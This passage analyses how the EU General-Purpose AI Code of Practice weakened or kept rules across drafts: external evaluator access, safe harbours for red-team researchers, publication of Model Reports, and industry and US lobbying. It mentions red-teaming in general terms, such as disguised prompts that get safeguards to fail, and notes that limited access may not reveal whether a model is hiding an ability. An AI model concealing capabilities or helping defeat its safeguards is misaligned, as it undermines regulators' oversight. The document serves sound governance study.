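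The third draft added a duty for companies to document the qualifications of their external assessors and the access, resources and support they had given them. The final text still requires a description of access and resources, while qualifications now come under the company's explanation of why it chose those assessors. These details make external results easier to judge, because finding nothing alarming after three days with the public version of a model means much less than finding nothing alarming after four weeks with a version that has no safeguards.

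A company may arrange for the evaluator to send information about these conditions directly to the AI Office instead of describing them itself. The reporting clauses provide for no other direct communication from evaluators to the AI Office, and the company decides whether to use this option.

Evaluators who work before release lost another protection. Measure 16.1 of the second draft required companies to ensure that assessors could "independently report results" and to guarantee that they would not retaliate against assessors, for example by restricting access to the model. Neither Measure II.11.1 of the third draft nor Appendix 3.5 of the final text repeats this. Measure 7.4 of the final text refers to letting evaluators "maintain control" over the publication of their findings, but this limits what the company may do with a report and does not help an evaluator whose contract gives the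 company a veto over publication.

### From independent testing to a safe harbour

All four versions of the Code also provided for outside testing after release, because tests before release cover only what a few testers think to try in a few weeks. Once a model is on the market, users find new ways to prompt it, connect it to other software and get round its safeguards.

Sub-Measure 17.2 of the first draft asked companies to enable "meaningful independent testing" after release, as appropriate. This could include giving researchers and the AI Office sufficient access, resources and assurances against retaliation. In an open question, the Chairs asked when research safe harbours and vulnerability reporting were appropriate.

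A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people for research done in good faith. Researchers need it because their work often resembles misuse. To test whether a model will help with a cyberattack, a researcher has to ask it to, perhaps hundreds of times and in disguised forms. This may break the company's terms of use, and the company could close the researcher's account or threaten legal action.

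Measure 16.2 of the second draft made the idea a commitment. Providers of closed models had to create a safe harbour and give external assessors "secure and non-restrictive access" under set rules of engagement. These providers could not restrict publication of findings that followed responsible disclosure. Releasing a model under an open-source licence also counted as giving access. If assessors sent the provider a report on risks, methods and proposed safeguards, the provider had to include it in the Model Report.

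The Chairs proposed six KPIs for this measure:

| KPI | What the company had to show |
|---|---|
| 16.2.1 | Published or implemented rules for access, disclosure and reporting |
| 16.2.2 | A bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding flaws, with guarantees against retaliation |
| 16.2.3 | Access for assessors within 30 days of a formal request, barring exceptional circumstances |
| 16.2.4 | A policy allowing assessors to publish after a 60-day notice period |
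| 16.2.5 | All independent test results included in the Model Report |
| 16.2.6 | Protection of assessors from legal or financial consequences if they acted in good faith and kept to the rules |

The Chairs noted that few respondents had objected to the clause in the first draft. This is weak evidence of support for a safe harbour, because that draft only suggested assurances against retaliation and set no deadlines. Objections followed once the second draft specified what companies would have to do.

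### Changes in the third draft

Stakeholders were concerned about the phrase "non-restrictive access". The Chairs responded in March that access through an API was enough. An API lets outside software send requests to a model, so researchers can test it without having a copy. Companies could also set stricter criteria for access to more sensitive versions.

In other respects, Measure II.11.2 offered researchers more than the second draft had. Companies had to run a research programme with access to the model as sold and to versions without certain mitigations, such as a "helpful-only" model, which its developer has not trained to refuse requests. Companies also had to give free credits for non-commercial research on systemic risks, and could not store and analyse researchers' inputs and outputs without express permission.

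The safe harbour now covered "legal or technical retaliation", which would presumably include closing an account. It protected assessors who did not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse personal data or use their findings to make threats, and who followed the company's disclosure process. That process could delay publication for at most 30 days after the assessor notified the company, unless publication would significantly increase systemic risks.

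The Chairs removed all six KPIs along with the rest. They had rejected many of the other KPIs because companies could game them, but that objection hardly applies to these six, since it is easy to check whether a researcher received access within 30 days or whether a policy permits publication after 60. The Chairs moved the rule on publication into the measure and shortened the period, but did not replace the deadline for access. They gave no reason for either change.

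The third draft relaxed the rule that all results had to go into the Model Report by letting companies consolidate them when they updated the report. The stated reason was that stakeholders had said reporting every external assessment would create unnecessary paperwork. This is plausible for a popular model, which might attract hundreds of small studies of uneven quality.

### Access and publication in the final text

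In the final text, access after release is part of Measure 3.5, on monitoring models on the market. Companies must give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators adequate free access to:

- the most capable version on the market with regard to the risk concerned;
- the version with the fewest safeguards against that risk;
- the written reasoning of both versions, where available.

Access to the written reasoning is new. The company may provide access through an API, on its premises, on its own hardware or by publishing the model for download.

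The exemption for similarly safe or safer models, which applies to tests before release, now limits this duty too. One of its conditions is that the company does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the model to cause harm. But exploratory research is most useful for finding problems the company did not foresee. A company that has overlooked such a problem may therefore be exempt from giving researchers the access they need to find it.

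Companies choose the evaluators using criteria they must publish. The Code sets no deadline for answering applications and does not say how many evaluators are adequate. The promise not to retaliate refers to "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means those the company has admitted. A doctoral student who was turned down and ran the same tests through an ordinary account would have a weaker claim to protection.

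The rule on evaluators' data also changed for tests after release. Companies may now access, store and analyse the results to assess and mitigate systemic risk, although they may not train models on the tests without permission. The stricter rule still applies to tests before release. A company has a good reason to watch how people use a version without safeguards, but this access also lets it see which weaknesses a critic is about to publish and prepare a reply.

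The final text keeps the safe harbour conditions much as they were in March and adds that evaluators must not intentionally use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety. The company cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless doing so is exceptionally necessary, for instance because disclosure would materially increase the risk. If a researcher reported a flaw on 7 September 2026, the second draft's KPI would have allowed publication from 6 November, the third draft from 7 October and the final text from 19 October.

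The final text drops the duty to put findings made after release into the Model Report. Measure 7.4 covers only the evaluators involved in the company's full risk assessment and outside security reviews. If other researchers' findings undermine the company's case that the risk is acceptable, the company must still update the report, but it does not have to attach the researchers' own account. The final text gives no reasons for these changes.

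### Publication and confidential reporting

If a researcher's findings appear only in the Model Report, the AI Office can act on them, but customers, other developers and other scientists do not know they exist. The researcher also cannot check whether the company has described the work fairly. A right to publish the study allows others to repeat the tests and the researcher to correct a misleading summary.

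Confidential reports can include details that would be dangerous to publish. If a researcher finds a series of prompts that makes a model explain how to grow a virus, the public paper can state that the safeguards failed, how often, and what kind of prompt worked. The AI Office also needs the prompts and the model's answers to judge how serious the failure is. A researcher who has only the right to publish must leave those out, and nothing in the final text obliges the company to pass them on unless the finding leads to an update of the Model Report.

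The right to publish is only a promise not to retaliate, which companies make when they sign the Code. Evaluators are not parties to the Code and would probably have to complain to the AI Office if a company broke its promise. A company can also decline to invite a critical evaluator to test its next model, and retaliation would be hard to prove. Evaluators who depend on repeated access therefore still have a reason to be cautious about what they publish.

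### Verdict on each element

| Element | First appeared in | Verdict | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing after release | First draft | Strengthened | Free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, but not for similarly safe models |
| Evaluators' reports from before release | Second draft | Softened | Only available reports, and only as far as confidentiality obligations allow |
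| Statement of disagreement | Second draft | Cut | Absent from the final text; the Chairs' notes on the relevant commitments do not mention it |
| Reasons for choosing an evaluator | Second draft | Kept | The exception for evaluators recognised by the AI Office is gone |
| Reasons for having no evaluator | Second draft | Kept | The company must show which exemption applied |
| Freedom of evaluators to report results from before release | Second draft | Cut | Explicit protection appears only in the measure on monitoring after release |
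| Safe harbour | Second draft | Kept | More precise conditions, but mainly for evaluators the company has admitted |
| Access within 30 days | Second draft | Cut | No deadline since the third draft |
| Publication after a notice period | Second draft | Strengthened | 30 business days instead of 60 days, with an exception for dangerous findings |
| Independent results from after release in the Model Report | Second draft | Cut | They matter only if they lead the company to update the report |
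| Description of evaluators' access and resources | Third draft | Kept | The evaluator may send it directly to the AI Office |

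## What had to be made public

People outside the AI Office can read only what the company or its evaluators publish. The first draft required companies to publish their Frameworks and Model Reports. The final text requires only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Publication as the rule in the first two drafts

Measure 22 of the European Commission's first draft required companies to publish both documents to help the public, the AI Office and businesses that build on the models understand and reduce systemic risks. The Chairs considered this especially important because the science of assessing these risks is young. New methods are likely to contain mistakes, and wider readership makes it easier to find them. The measure set no deadline, so a company could have published a report months after releasing a model.

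Companies could redact information whose release would substantially increase systemic risk, as well as sensitive commercial information if the damage from revealing it was disproportionate to the benefit for society. In their open questions, the Chairs asked when transparency might increase risks and how much extra work the measure would cause. Many developers already published model cards or system cards, which accompany a release and describe a model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

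Providers objected that publishing Model Reports was overly burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. In response, Commitment 21 of the second draft still required publication as a minimum but let them publish "similar documents", such as model cards or system cards, instead. This gave providers much more freedom, because the Code prescribed the contents of a Model Report, while providers largely decide what to put in a system card.

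The Chairs eased the duty only by accepting system cards. They said they had also eased it by letting companies redact sensitive commercial information of minimal benefit to society, but the first draft had already allowed this in almost the same words.

The complaint about the burden has some merit, because a company has to check a long technical report for trade secrets and for details that could help an attacker before publishing it, and again after each update. But the company must write the report for the AI Office anyway, and a developer that already publishes system cards has staff who do this kind of checking.

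Three proposed KPIs added deadlines:

- KPI 21.1 gave companies 15 working days to publish a new or updated Framework after sending it to the AI Office.
- KPI 21.2 gave them five days after a model's release on the EU market to publish the Model Report.
- KPI 21.3 gave them the same five days to publish a summary of the report, for example a system card describing the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards.

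If a company had confirmed a new Framework on 7 September 2026, it would have had to send the Framework to the AI Office by 14 September and publish it by 5 October. If the company had released a model on 21 September, the report or system card would have been due by 26 September. The public could therefore have read about the model's tests before seeing the Framework it was released under.

The KPIs also matched the commitment poorly. A company that published only a system card would have met Commitment 21 and KPI 21.3 but missed KPI 21.2. The Chairs probably meant the two KPIs as alternatives but did not state this in the draft.

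### The necessity condition in the third draft

Commitment II.16 of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required companies to publish information about systemic risks only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". Measure II.16.1 described the relevant information as anything that could improve public knowledge of the risks, society's resilience to them, or their detection.

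The Chairs wrote that they had made the duty conditional "to better align with the AI Act". They did not repeat the complaint about the burden, and said that publishing such documents was already common practice in the industry.

When the condition was met, the third draft was stricter than the second in one respect, because a system card that listed only scores would no longer have been enough. A company could satisfy the measure by publishing its Framework and either the Model Report or a summary of it. The summary had to give the reasons for the release, the safeguards, and the methods and results of the risk assessment, including details that established the rigour of the evaluations.

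The Chairs dropped the deadlines along with the other KPIs and gave no separate reason. Their objection that companies could game the KPIs hardly applies to a publication date. Companies now had to publish the Framework after giving it to the AI Office and the report after the release, with no deadline for either.

### Summaries in the final text

Measure 10.2 of the final text by Samwald and colleagues begins "If and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", so the condition determines both whether a company must publish and how much. It is slightly easier to meet than in the third draft, from March, which referred to both assessment and mitigation. Publication now has to be necessary for only one of them.

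The company publishes and updates summaries of its Framework and of each Model Report. The summary of a Model Report must include "high-level descriptions" of the risk assessment results and of the safeguards. The measure no longer mentions evaluation methods, rigour or the reasons for release. A company may still publish the full documents, but a summary is enough.

The rule on redactions also became looser. Under the first three drafts, companies could remove sensitive commercial information only if the harm from revealing it outweighed the benefit to society. The final text dropped that test, so a company that wants to withhold the number of hours it spent on elicitation only has to show that the number is commercially sensitive. Companies also do not have to mark what they have removed, so a reader may not know that a summary left out an important limitation.

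A company does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. If all its models qualify, it does not have to publish a summary of its Framework either. This avoids a series of nearly identical documents, but a reference model from before 10 July 2025 may never have had a Model Report. In that case, the Code would not require any public account of either model's risks.

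The exemption's scope is also unclear. Appendix 2.2 defines similarity for one systemic risk at a time, but Measure 10.2 refers only to a similarly safe or safer model. A company could therefore argue that a new model qualifies because it resembles its predecessor in hacking, even if it is much better at biology. The better reading is that the model must qualify for every identified risk, since the Code requires its terms to be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

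| Version | What companies had to publish | Condition | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Framework and Model Reports | None | None |
| Second draft | Framework, and Model Reports or similar documents | None | Proposed KPIs of 15 working days and five days |
| Third draft | Framework, and Model Reports or summaries that covered methods | Necessary to assess and mitigate risk | None |
| Final text | Summaries of both, with high-level results | Necessary to assess or mitigate risk; similar models exempt | None |

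### Who decides whether publication is necessary

Measure 10.2 does not specify who decides whether to publish a summary. In practice the company decides first, because it can publish or withhold one without asking anyone. The AI Office can disagree afterwards. The glossary of the final text counts measures under Commitment 10 as systemic risk mitigation, so the choice to publish or withhold is arguably one of the key mitigation decisions that a company must record and show to the AI Office on request.

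A company that publishes no summary for a new model does not have to explain why to the public, so readers cannot tell whether it considered publication unnecessary, relied on the exemption or broke the Code.

How much a company must publish depends on how strictly one reads "necessary". Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in hospital software, and the company reports this to the AI Office and offers the model only to vetted customers. On a strict reading, these steps control the risk, so the company need not publish anything. On a broader reading, publication is still necessary, because other developers may soon release similar models, and hospitals and their software suppliers need to know this so that the suppliers can repair their products first.

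The third draft supported the broader reading because it listed public knowledge and society's resilience among the purposes of publication. The final text omits that list, which makes the strict reading easier to defend. The AI Office could settle the question by issuing guidance, since the Code is to be read together with any guidance from the Office. The Office also chairs the Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up to apply the Code consistently, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

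### Whether a duty to publish exceeds the AI Act

The Chairs reported the providers' legal objection in the second draft without the reasoning behind it. The Act supports an argument along these lines:

1. Article 55 does not require providers to publish evaluation results.
2. The legislators did require publication elsewhere. Under Article 53, providers must publish a summary of the content they used for training.
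3. Article 78 requires authorities to protect the confidential information they receive, including trade secrets. This suggests that the legislators expected such information to stay between the company and the regulator.
4. A code of practice helps companies show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55, so it should not demand more than those articles do.
5. A general duty to publish Model Reports therefore goes beyond the Act.

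The contrast with training content is the best part of this argument, because it shows that the legislators knew how to require publication and did not require it for evaluations. The point about Article 78 is much weaker, because that article binds those who receive the information and does not prevent a company from publishing its own results. If anything, it makes publication by companies more important, since the AI Office generally cannot release confidential parts of the reports.

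Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks but doesn't list the means. The claim that a code may not add to the Act overlooks this. If hospitals can protect themselves only when they know what a model can do, telling the public mitigates the risk, just as filtering the model's outputs does. The third draft used this reasoning when it cited the duty to assess and mitigate risks as the legal basis for publication.

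The objection therefore works against a duty to publish every report regardless of its use, but not against a duty to publish what helps control a risk. The necessity condition is a reasonable answer, but the Chairs could also have met the objection by requiring companies to publish unless they showed that publication was unnecessary and made their reasons public. The Act did not force the Chairs to let companies decide first whether publication was necessary, or to remove evaluation methods from the summary.

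### Why readers need the methods

Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, argued in its response to the final Code that more transparency would encourage independent evaluations of models. It asked for later versions to give more guidance on what companies should make public. Its comments concerned information about models in general, but the argument applies especially to safety tests, because outside researchers need to see an evaluation to check it.

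Suppose a company reports that its model solved 24 of 60 hacking tasks, or 40 percent. If the model had one attempt at each task, it is fairly capable at hacking. If it had ten attempts at each and the company counted any success, the same result could come from a model that succeeds on 5 percent of attempts. With one attempt per task, that model would solve about three of the 60 on average. A reader who does not know the number of attempts cannot tell the two models apart.

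The first draft would have required the company to publish enough detail for an expert to notice the difference, unless it had grounds to redact that detail. Under the second draft, whether an expert could notice it would have depended on what the company put in its system card. The third draft's summary should have included the number of attempts as part of the methodology. Under the final text, the company could write that the model solves some hacking tasks but remains below its risk limit, without giving the score or the number of attempts.

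The AI Office can still ask about the attempts, but an outside specialist might notice something officials miss, for example that the solutions to half the tasks were already online when the company trained the model. Publication would also let researchers repeat the test on other models and see whether 40 percent is unusual.

Companies have good reasons not to publish test questions or the prompts that defeat a safeguard. But they can still publish how many tasks they used, how many attempts they allowed, how they scored them and how long the testers worked.

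### What signatories have published since August 2025

Companies do not have to label the documents they publish under Measure 10.2, and the European Commission's page on the Code lists the signatories but has no register of their Frameworks or summaries. This makes it hard to tell which documents companies published because of the Code.

For Frameworks, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared several developers' policies with the Code in November 2025. The table combines that comparison's dates for four signatories with two later publications.

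| Company | Document | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | 14 May 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | 20 August 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | 22 September 2025 |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | 19 December 2025 |
| OpenAI | Outline of how its practices fit the Code | July 2026 |

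The OpenAI and Anthropic policies from spring 2025 predate the final Code, so Measure 10.2 cannot have caused their publication. The xAI and Google DeepMind documents appeared after the duties began, but both companies may have had other reasons to publish them. In its statement on signing the Code, Anthropic wrote that the required Frameworks build on its Responsible Scaling Policy. It is unclear from this how closely the public policy matches the Framework the AI Office receives.

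Anthropic's compliance framework has a clearer legal origin. Anthropic published it under SB 53, a California law that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. European readers also benefit from this requirement.

Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI published an outline of how its practices fit the Code. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that it covered the company's work on safety, security and transparency. Such an outline is useful, but it does not replace a summary of the results for a particular model.

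Readers cannot assess an evaluation from these policies alone, because the Code places the tests of a given model in its Model Report. The public counterpart of that report is usually the system card, which the Chairs said in 2024 typically accompanies such models. Readers can partly check the methods if the card is detailed, but the Code does not guarantee that level of detail.

Even readers with more information have trouble comparing results. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found that evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. It also found that evaluations less consistently cover trusted access programmes, in which selected customers use a model under different conditions from the public. A summary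 that covers only the standard version could therefore omit the version with the greater biological risk.

A list of methods may leave out some of the most important choices. Martino Lena (2026) pointed out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that companies decide what "safe" means, when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposed a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without prescribing them. Her criticism applies more to signatories' public documents than to their confidential ones, because signatories must justify their criteria for acceptable risk to the AI Office. In the hacking example, a published entry saying that the company stopped after ten attempts, and why, would let readers judge whether it stopped too early.

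### Verdict on each element

| Element | First appeared in | Verdict | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of the Framework | First draft | Softened | A summary is enough, and only where necessary |
| Publication of Model Reports | First draft | Softened | A summary is enough, only where necessary, and similar models are exempt |
| Public detail on evaluation methods | First draft | Cut | The summary needs only high-level results and safeguards |
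| Commercial secrets weighed against public benefit | First draft | Cut | Companies may remove sensitive commercial information without this test |
| Shorter document in place of the Model Report | Second draft | Kept | Now the standard form of publication, with little required content |
| Publication deadlines | Second draft | Cut | Proposed only as KPIs, and absent since the third draft |
| Reasons for release in the public summary | Third draft | Cut | Companies give them only to the AI Office |

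## How companies and the US government pressed for lighter duties

In their notes to the drafts, the Chairs attributed many objections to "providers" without naming a company. Some companies also set out their demands in papers to national governments. Several of these papers are in Germany's public lobby register and show which evaluation duties the companies opposed, and when.

### The channels open to companies

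Companies that develop general-purpose models could attend workshops with the Chairs that were closed to other participants. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint report by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, cites sources who said the other participants never received minutes of these workshops, despite a commitment to share them. The AI Act gives some basis for treating the companies differently. Under Article 56, providers may take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and other groups may "support the process". Providers also know best what a proposed test would involve. But if a company claims in a closed workshop that a duty is unworkable, nobody outside the workshop can respond to the claim.

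Companies also met the Commission in private. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google complained at a January 2025 meeting that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers in the process. Other stakeholders did heavily outnumber developers, but they did not have greater access to the Chairs.

All participants could give written feedback on the same form. The survey response of COMMUNIA (2025), an association that promotes the public domain, shows the form used for the second draft. Participants rated each commitment on a scale from "should be removed in its entirety" to "close to where it needs to be", and could explain each rating in up to 3,000 characters. A company with a large policy team could fill in far more of the form than a charity with one person following the Code.

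Companies could also press their case through national governments, whose representatives sit on the AI Board, which would assess the finished Code. Google Germany's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), an entry in the lobby register, lists six papers that the company sent to three German ministries and to members of parliament between October 2024 and February 2025. One of them, 102 pages long, went to the economy ministry on 15 January, the day the survey on the second draft closed. Microsoft Deutschland's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) lists four papers sent to the same ministry between December 2024 and April 2025.

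Companies and their associations also applied pressure in public. In early January 2025, eight digital industry lobbies told the Commission that the Code would add requirements not in the Act (Stieffatre, 2025, *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"*). On 4 February, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" and opposed signing it. Google also cast doubt on whether it would take part. About a week later, the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden".

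The threat not to sign gave companies leverage because a voluntary code that the largest developers ignored would have looked like a failure. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters wanted to give companies enough to get them to sign, but not everything. Refusing was also risky for the companies, because the Commission could impose common rules if the Code failed.

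### What the companies wanted changed

The most detailed demands are in *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a confidential joint paper by providers of general-purpose models. It does not list the companies that endorsed it. The paper appeals directly to the Chairs and the AI Office, and Google also sent it to the German digital ministry on 25 February 2025, two weeks before the third draft. These were its main requests on evaluations and reporting:

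| Clause in the second draft | What the companies asked for |
|---|---|
| Evidence at set milestones during training (Measure 6.2) | More flexibility, without prescribed milestones |
| Evaluations repeated every six months (Measure 6.4) | New evaluations only after material changes |
| Sharing of evaluation tools and good practice (Measure 10.8) | Removal |
| Evaluators' access to the inside of the model (Measure 10.9) | Access through an API only |
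| Regular checks on whether a company followed its Framework (Commitment 15) | Removal |
| External assessment before release (Measure 16.1) | Optional |
| Statement of disagreement with an assessor (Measure 16.1) | Removal |
| Reasons for choosing an assessor (Measure 16.1) | Only if the AI Office requests them |
| "Non-restrictive" access after release (Measure 16.2) | Access through an API only, with publication at the company's discretion |
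| Publication of risk documents (Commitment 21) | Removal of parts "without tangible safety benefits" |

The companies called Measures 10.9 and 16.2 "a red line". Measure 10.9 provided for white-box and grey-box access, which let a tester examine all or some of a model's internal workings. The companies argued that this access could create security vulnerabilities, expose intellectual property and conflict with the Code's own security rules. Giving an evaluator a copy of the model creates a real risk of theft, but the risk is much smaller if the evaluator works under supervision on the company's own computers. A tester who can only send prompts through an ordinary API may not be able to tell whether a model lacks an ability or is hiding it.

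The companies proposed that the Code encourage, rather than require, external assessment before release, and only when a model posed additional risk and the company lacked the expertise or information to assess it. They wanted "additional" to mean something like "substantial". A large developer with its own biology and cybersecurity specialists would rarely have met both conditions, even if its new model was very dangerous.

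They also wanted to bar external assessors from publishing their results, arguing that publication "could disincentivize necessary cooperation". A company may be more open with a tester who cannot publish. Under these proposals, the company would also have decided whether to hire an assessor and whether anyone outside could read the findings, and it would not have had to tell the AI Office where it disagreed with the findings. The paper argues that explaining the choice of assessor on request "maintains the same incentives" with less paperwork. It gives no separate reason for dropping the statement of disagreement.

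In the paper, the companies proposed replacing a description of all tests and results with "a general statement explaining any testing", because results might contain trade secrets. The proposal concerned the technical documentation in the Code's transparency part, which applied to all general-purpose models, and not the Model Report. It still shows how little detail on testing some providers were willing to write down.

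Google made similar points in shorter papers for politicians. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which it sent to the German finance ministry on 17 February 2025, argues that mandatory third-party risk assessments could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks. It also calls the public transparency requirements excessive and says the KPIs set "perverse incentives". On the same day, Google sent members of the German parliament a one-page note, *AI Act Code of Practice*, which describes external risk assessments as compulsory at every step of AI development. This exaggerated the second draft's requirement, which applied only before market placement and had exemptions.

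Microsoft criticised the engineering-hours KPIs more specifically. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, which it sent to the economy ministry on 10 February, argues that fixed percentages would discourage companies from automating red-teaming. This is a good objection, because a company that built a tool to do 1,000 hours of testing in 100 would have tested just as much but moved further from the target. The paper also opposes six-monthly reports on whether companies followed their Frameworks and whether those Frameworks were adequate. It suggests external research, responsible disclosure and bug bounty programmes as alternatives to "non-restrictive" access.

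Microsoft was also behind *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, the paper that argued for voluntary external testing because qualified assessors were scarce. It sent this paper to the economy ministry on 8 April 2025. The paper also asks for three changes to reporting and evaluation duties:

- It wants the Chairs to remove Measure II.9.2, the adequacy assessment of each planned model, because a report due four weeks after notification would usually come before training had finished and give a "premature, incomplete, and misleading picture".
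- It wants companies to report only confirmed serious incidents, with reports on near-misses left voluntary.
- It would limit multilingual evaluations to the languages a company claims to support.

The first complaint is right that nobody can test a model that does not yet exist, but the AI Office could have used the assessment to question a company's plans while the company could still change them.

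Companies appear to have coordinated their positions. Microsoft's paper of 10 February and the joint paper Google sent two weeks later both begin a passage with "Overly detailed technical documentation expectations raise significant concerns" and continue in almost the same words. Corporate Europe Observatory found identical wording in other Google and Microsoft papers, on whether discrimination should count as a systemic risk. Similar objections from several companies may therefore come from a single shared text, so counting submissions could overstate how many companies reached the same view independently.

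Unlike developers that wanted less disclosure, Hugging Face criticised the third draft in its comments, *EU AI Act* (2025), for "diminishing transparency requirements overall", which it considered a concern for smaller organisations. The company runs a platform for sharing AI models and was on the reported list for the provider workshops. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for legal commentary, shared the companies' legal objection to external testing, arguing that the Act did not provide for external evaluators before release.

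### Complaints about copyright

Many of the industry's best-known complaints concerned copyright, not safety testing. The joint paper of February 2025 opposed both the proposed point of contact for copyright complaints and due diligence on datasets bought from third parties. Google and Microsoft objected that companies would have to prove compliance in advance. In a document for the Swedish government, BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' organisations, called copyright the "make or break" chapter.

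An AI governance worker at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had also resisted external evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". This is one anonymous account, but the public statements are consistent with it. A company that called the Code unworkable without saying why may have been thinking mainly of copyright, so its statement is poor evidence of pressure on the reporting clauses. The lobby-register papers are better evidence because they name the measures.

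### The Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl investigation

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two non-profits that campaign against corporate influence on politics, published their investigation at the end of April 2025. They had interviewed participants, some anonymously, and analysed confidential papers by Meta, Google, Microsoft and others. They concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" and had successfully lobbied for a much weaker Code.

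They report that more than 1,000 stakeholders had expressed interest in taking part and that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported list for the provider workshops. About 350 other organisations could not attend these workshops.

In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute or write comments, only react with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to one participant, the organisers told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

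This is good evidence of unequal access, but it does not show how much the companies gained from it. The investigators' clearest example of influence is a change to the list of systemic risks. Google and Microsoft had asked the Chairs to make large-scale illegal discrimination an optional risk, and the third draft did so. This suggests influence, but the Chairs may have made the change because they accepted the legal argument that this risk was not specific to the most capable models. The investigators did not trace a change in any clause on evaluation reporting to a company's request. They also published their findings more than two months before the final text appeared, so the findings do not cover the last changes.

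The two groups also raised a concern about the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process: the firms Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank Centre for European Policy Studies. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Intellera belonged to the Accenture group, which sells services built on generative AI, and the think tank had several large technology companies as paying members. In June, the groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*.

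Insiders said the consultants' work included reviewing or summarising written feedback for the drafters. A slanted summary could have affected the text, but the groups cited no example of one. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but might be politically problematic.

The Commission rejected the charge of favouritism. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said nobody had received "structural favouring" and all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels", Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. His statement describes the written surveys well but not the provider workshops, which the Commission had announced as a separate part of the process.

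### Access to the final draft

The Commission missed the 2 May deadline partly because participants wanted more time. An EU official told Euronews (2025) that the Commission had received "a number of requests" to extend the consultations, but did not say who had made them.

On 30 June, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies, in the closing stage, bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Oueslati had earlier argued for mandatory external testing. They did not name the companies that had seen the text or explain how they knew.

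They also argued that the Commission had weakened its own position by treating signatures from large technology companies as the measure of success, which let companies use a refusal to sign as a bargaining tool. They thought Meta's refusal probably had little to do with the Code's content, because Meta had announced it months before the text was final. In their view, the Commission should resist the companies' demands and could adopt the Code without their signatures.

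Some support for the charge came after publication. Several members of the European Parliament complained in a letter that "most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft" while Parliament was not consulted on significant changes, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The word "reportedly" suggests that the members were also relying on other people's accounts. Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, wrote that participants had received an overview of the final text at the closing plenary on 3 July, and that the Chairs and the AI Office had spent two months trying to accommodate industry's concerns as far as possible.

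Seeing the full text rather than an overview matters for reporting duties, because many of them depend on a few words. For example, the final text allows companies to deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late under certain conditions. A company that had seen this clause could have suggested a longer period or looser conditions, while a participant who had only heard a summary might not have known it existed.

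The day after the Code was published, Dawn (2025) reported that EU officials denied the Commission had watered it down under industry pressure in the final months of drafting. The denial is partly right about evaluation reporting. In those months, the Chairs removed evaluation methods from the required public summary, but they also added a duty to send the AI Office random samples of model inputs and outputs, which companies are unlikely to have requested. These changes alone do not show whether companies asked for the concessions or the Chairs made them for other reasons.

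### The US government's letter

The US government publicly criticised European AI rules before it intervened on the Code. At the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". That month, the Trump administration threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes or fines on large US technology companies. Together, the speech and the threat made a dispute with Washington riskier, though neither concerned evaluation reports.

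In April, the US Mission to the EU sent a letter about the third draft to the Commission and several European governments. Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025) first reported it on 25 April in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*. The Mission opposed adopting the Code in its current form and argued that several elements had no basis in the AI Act, a point companies had been making for months. It also called the Code "excessively burdensome", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*.

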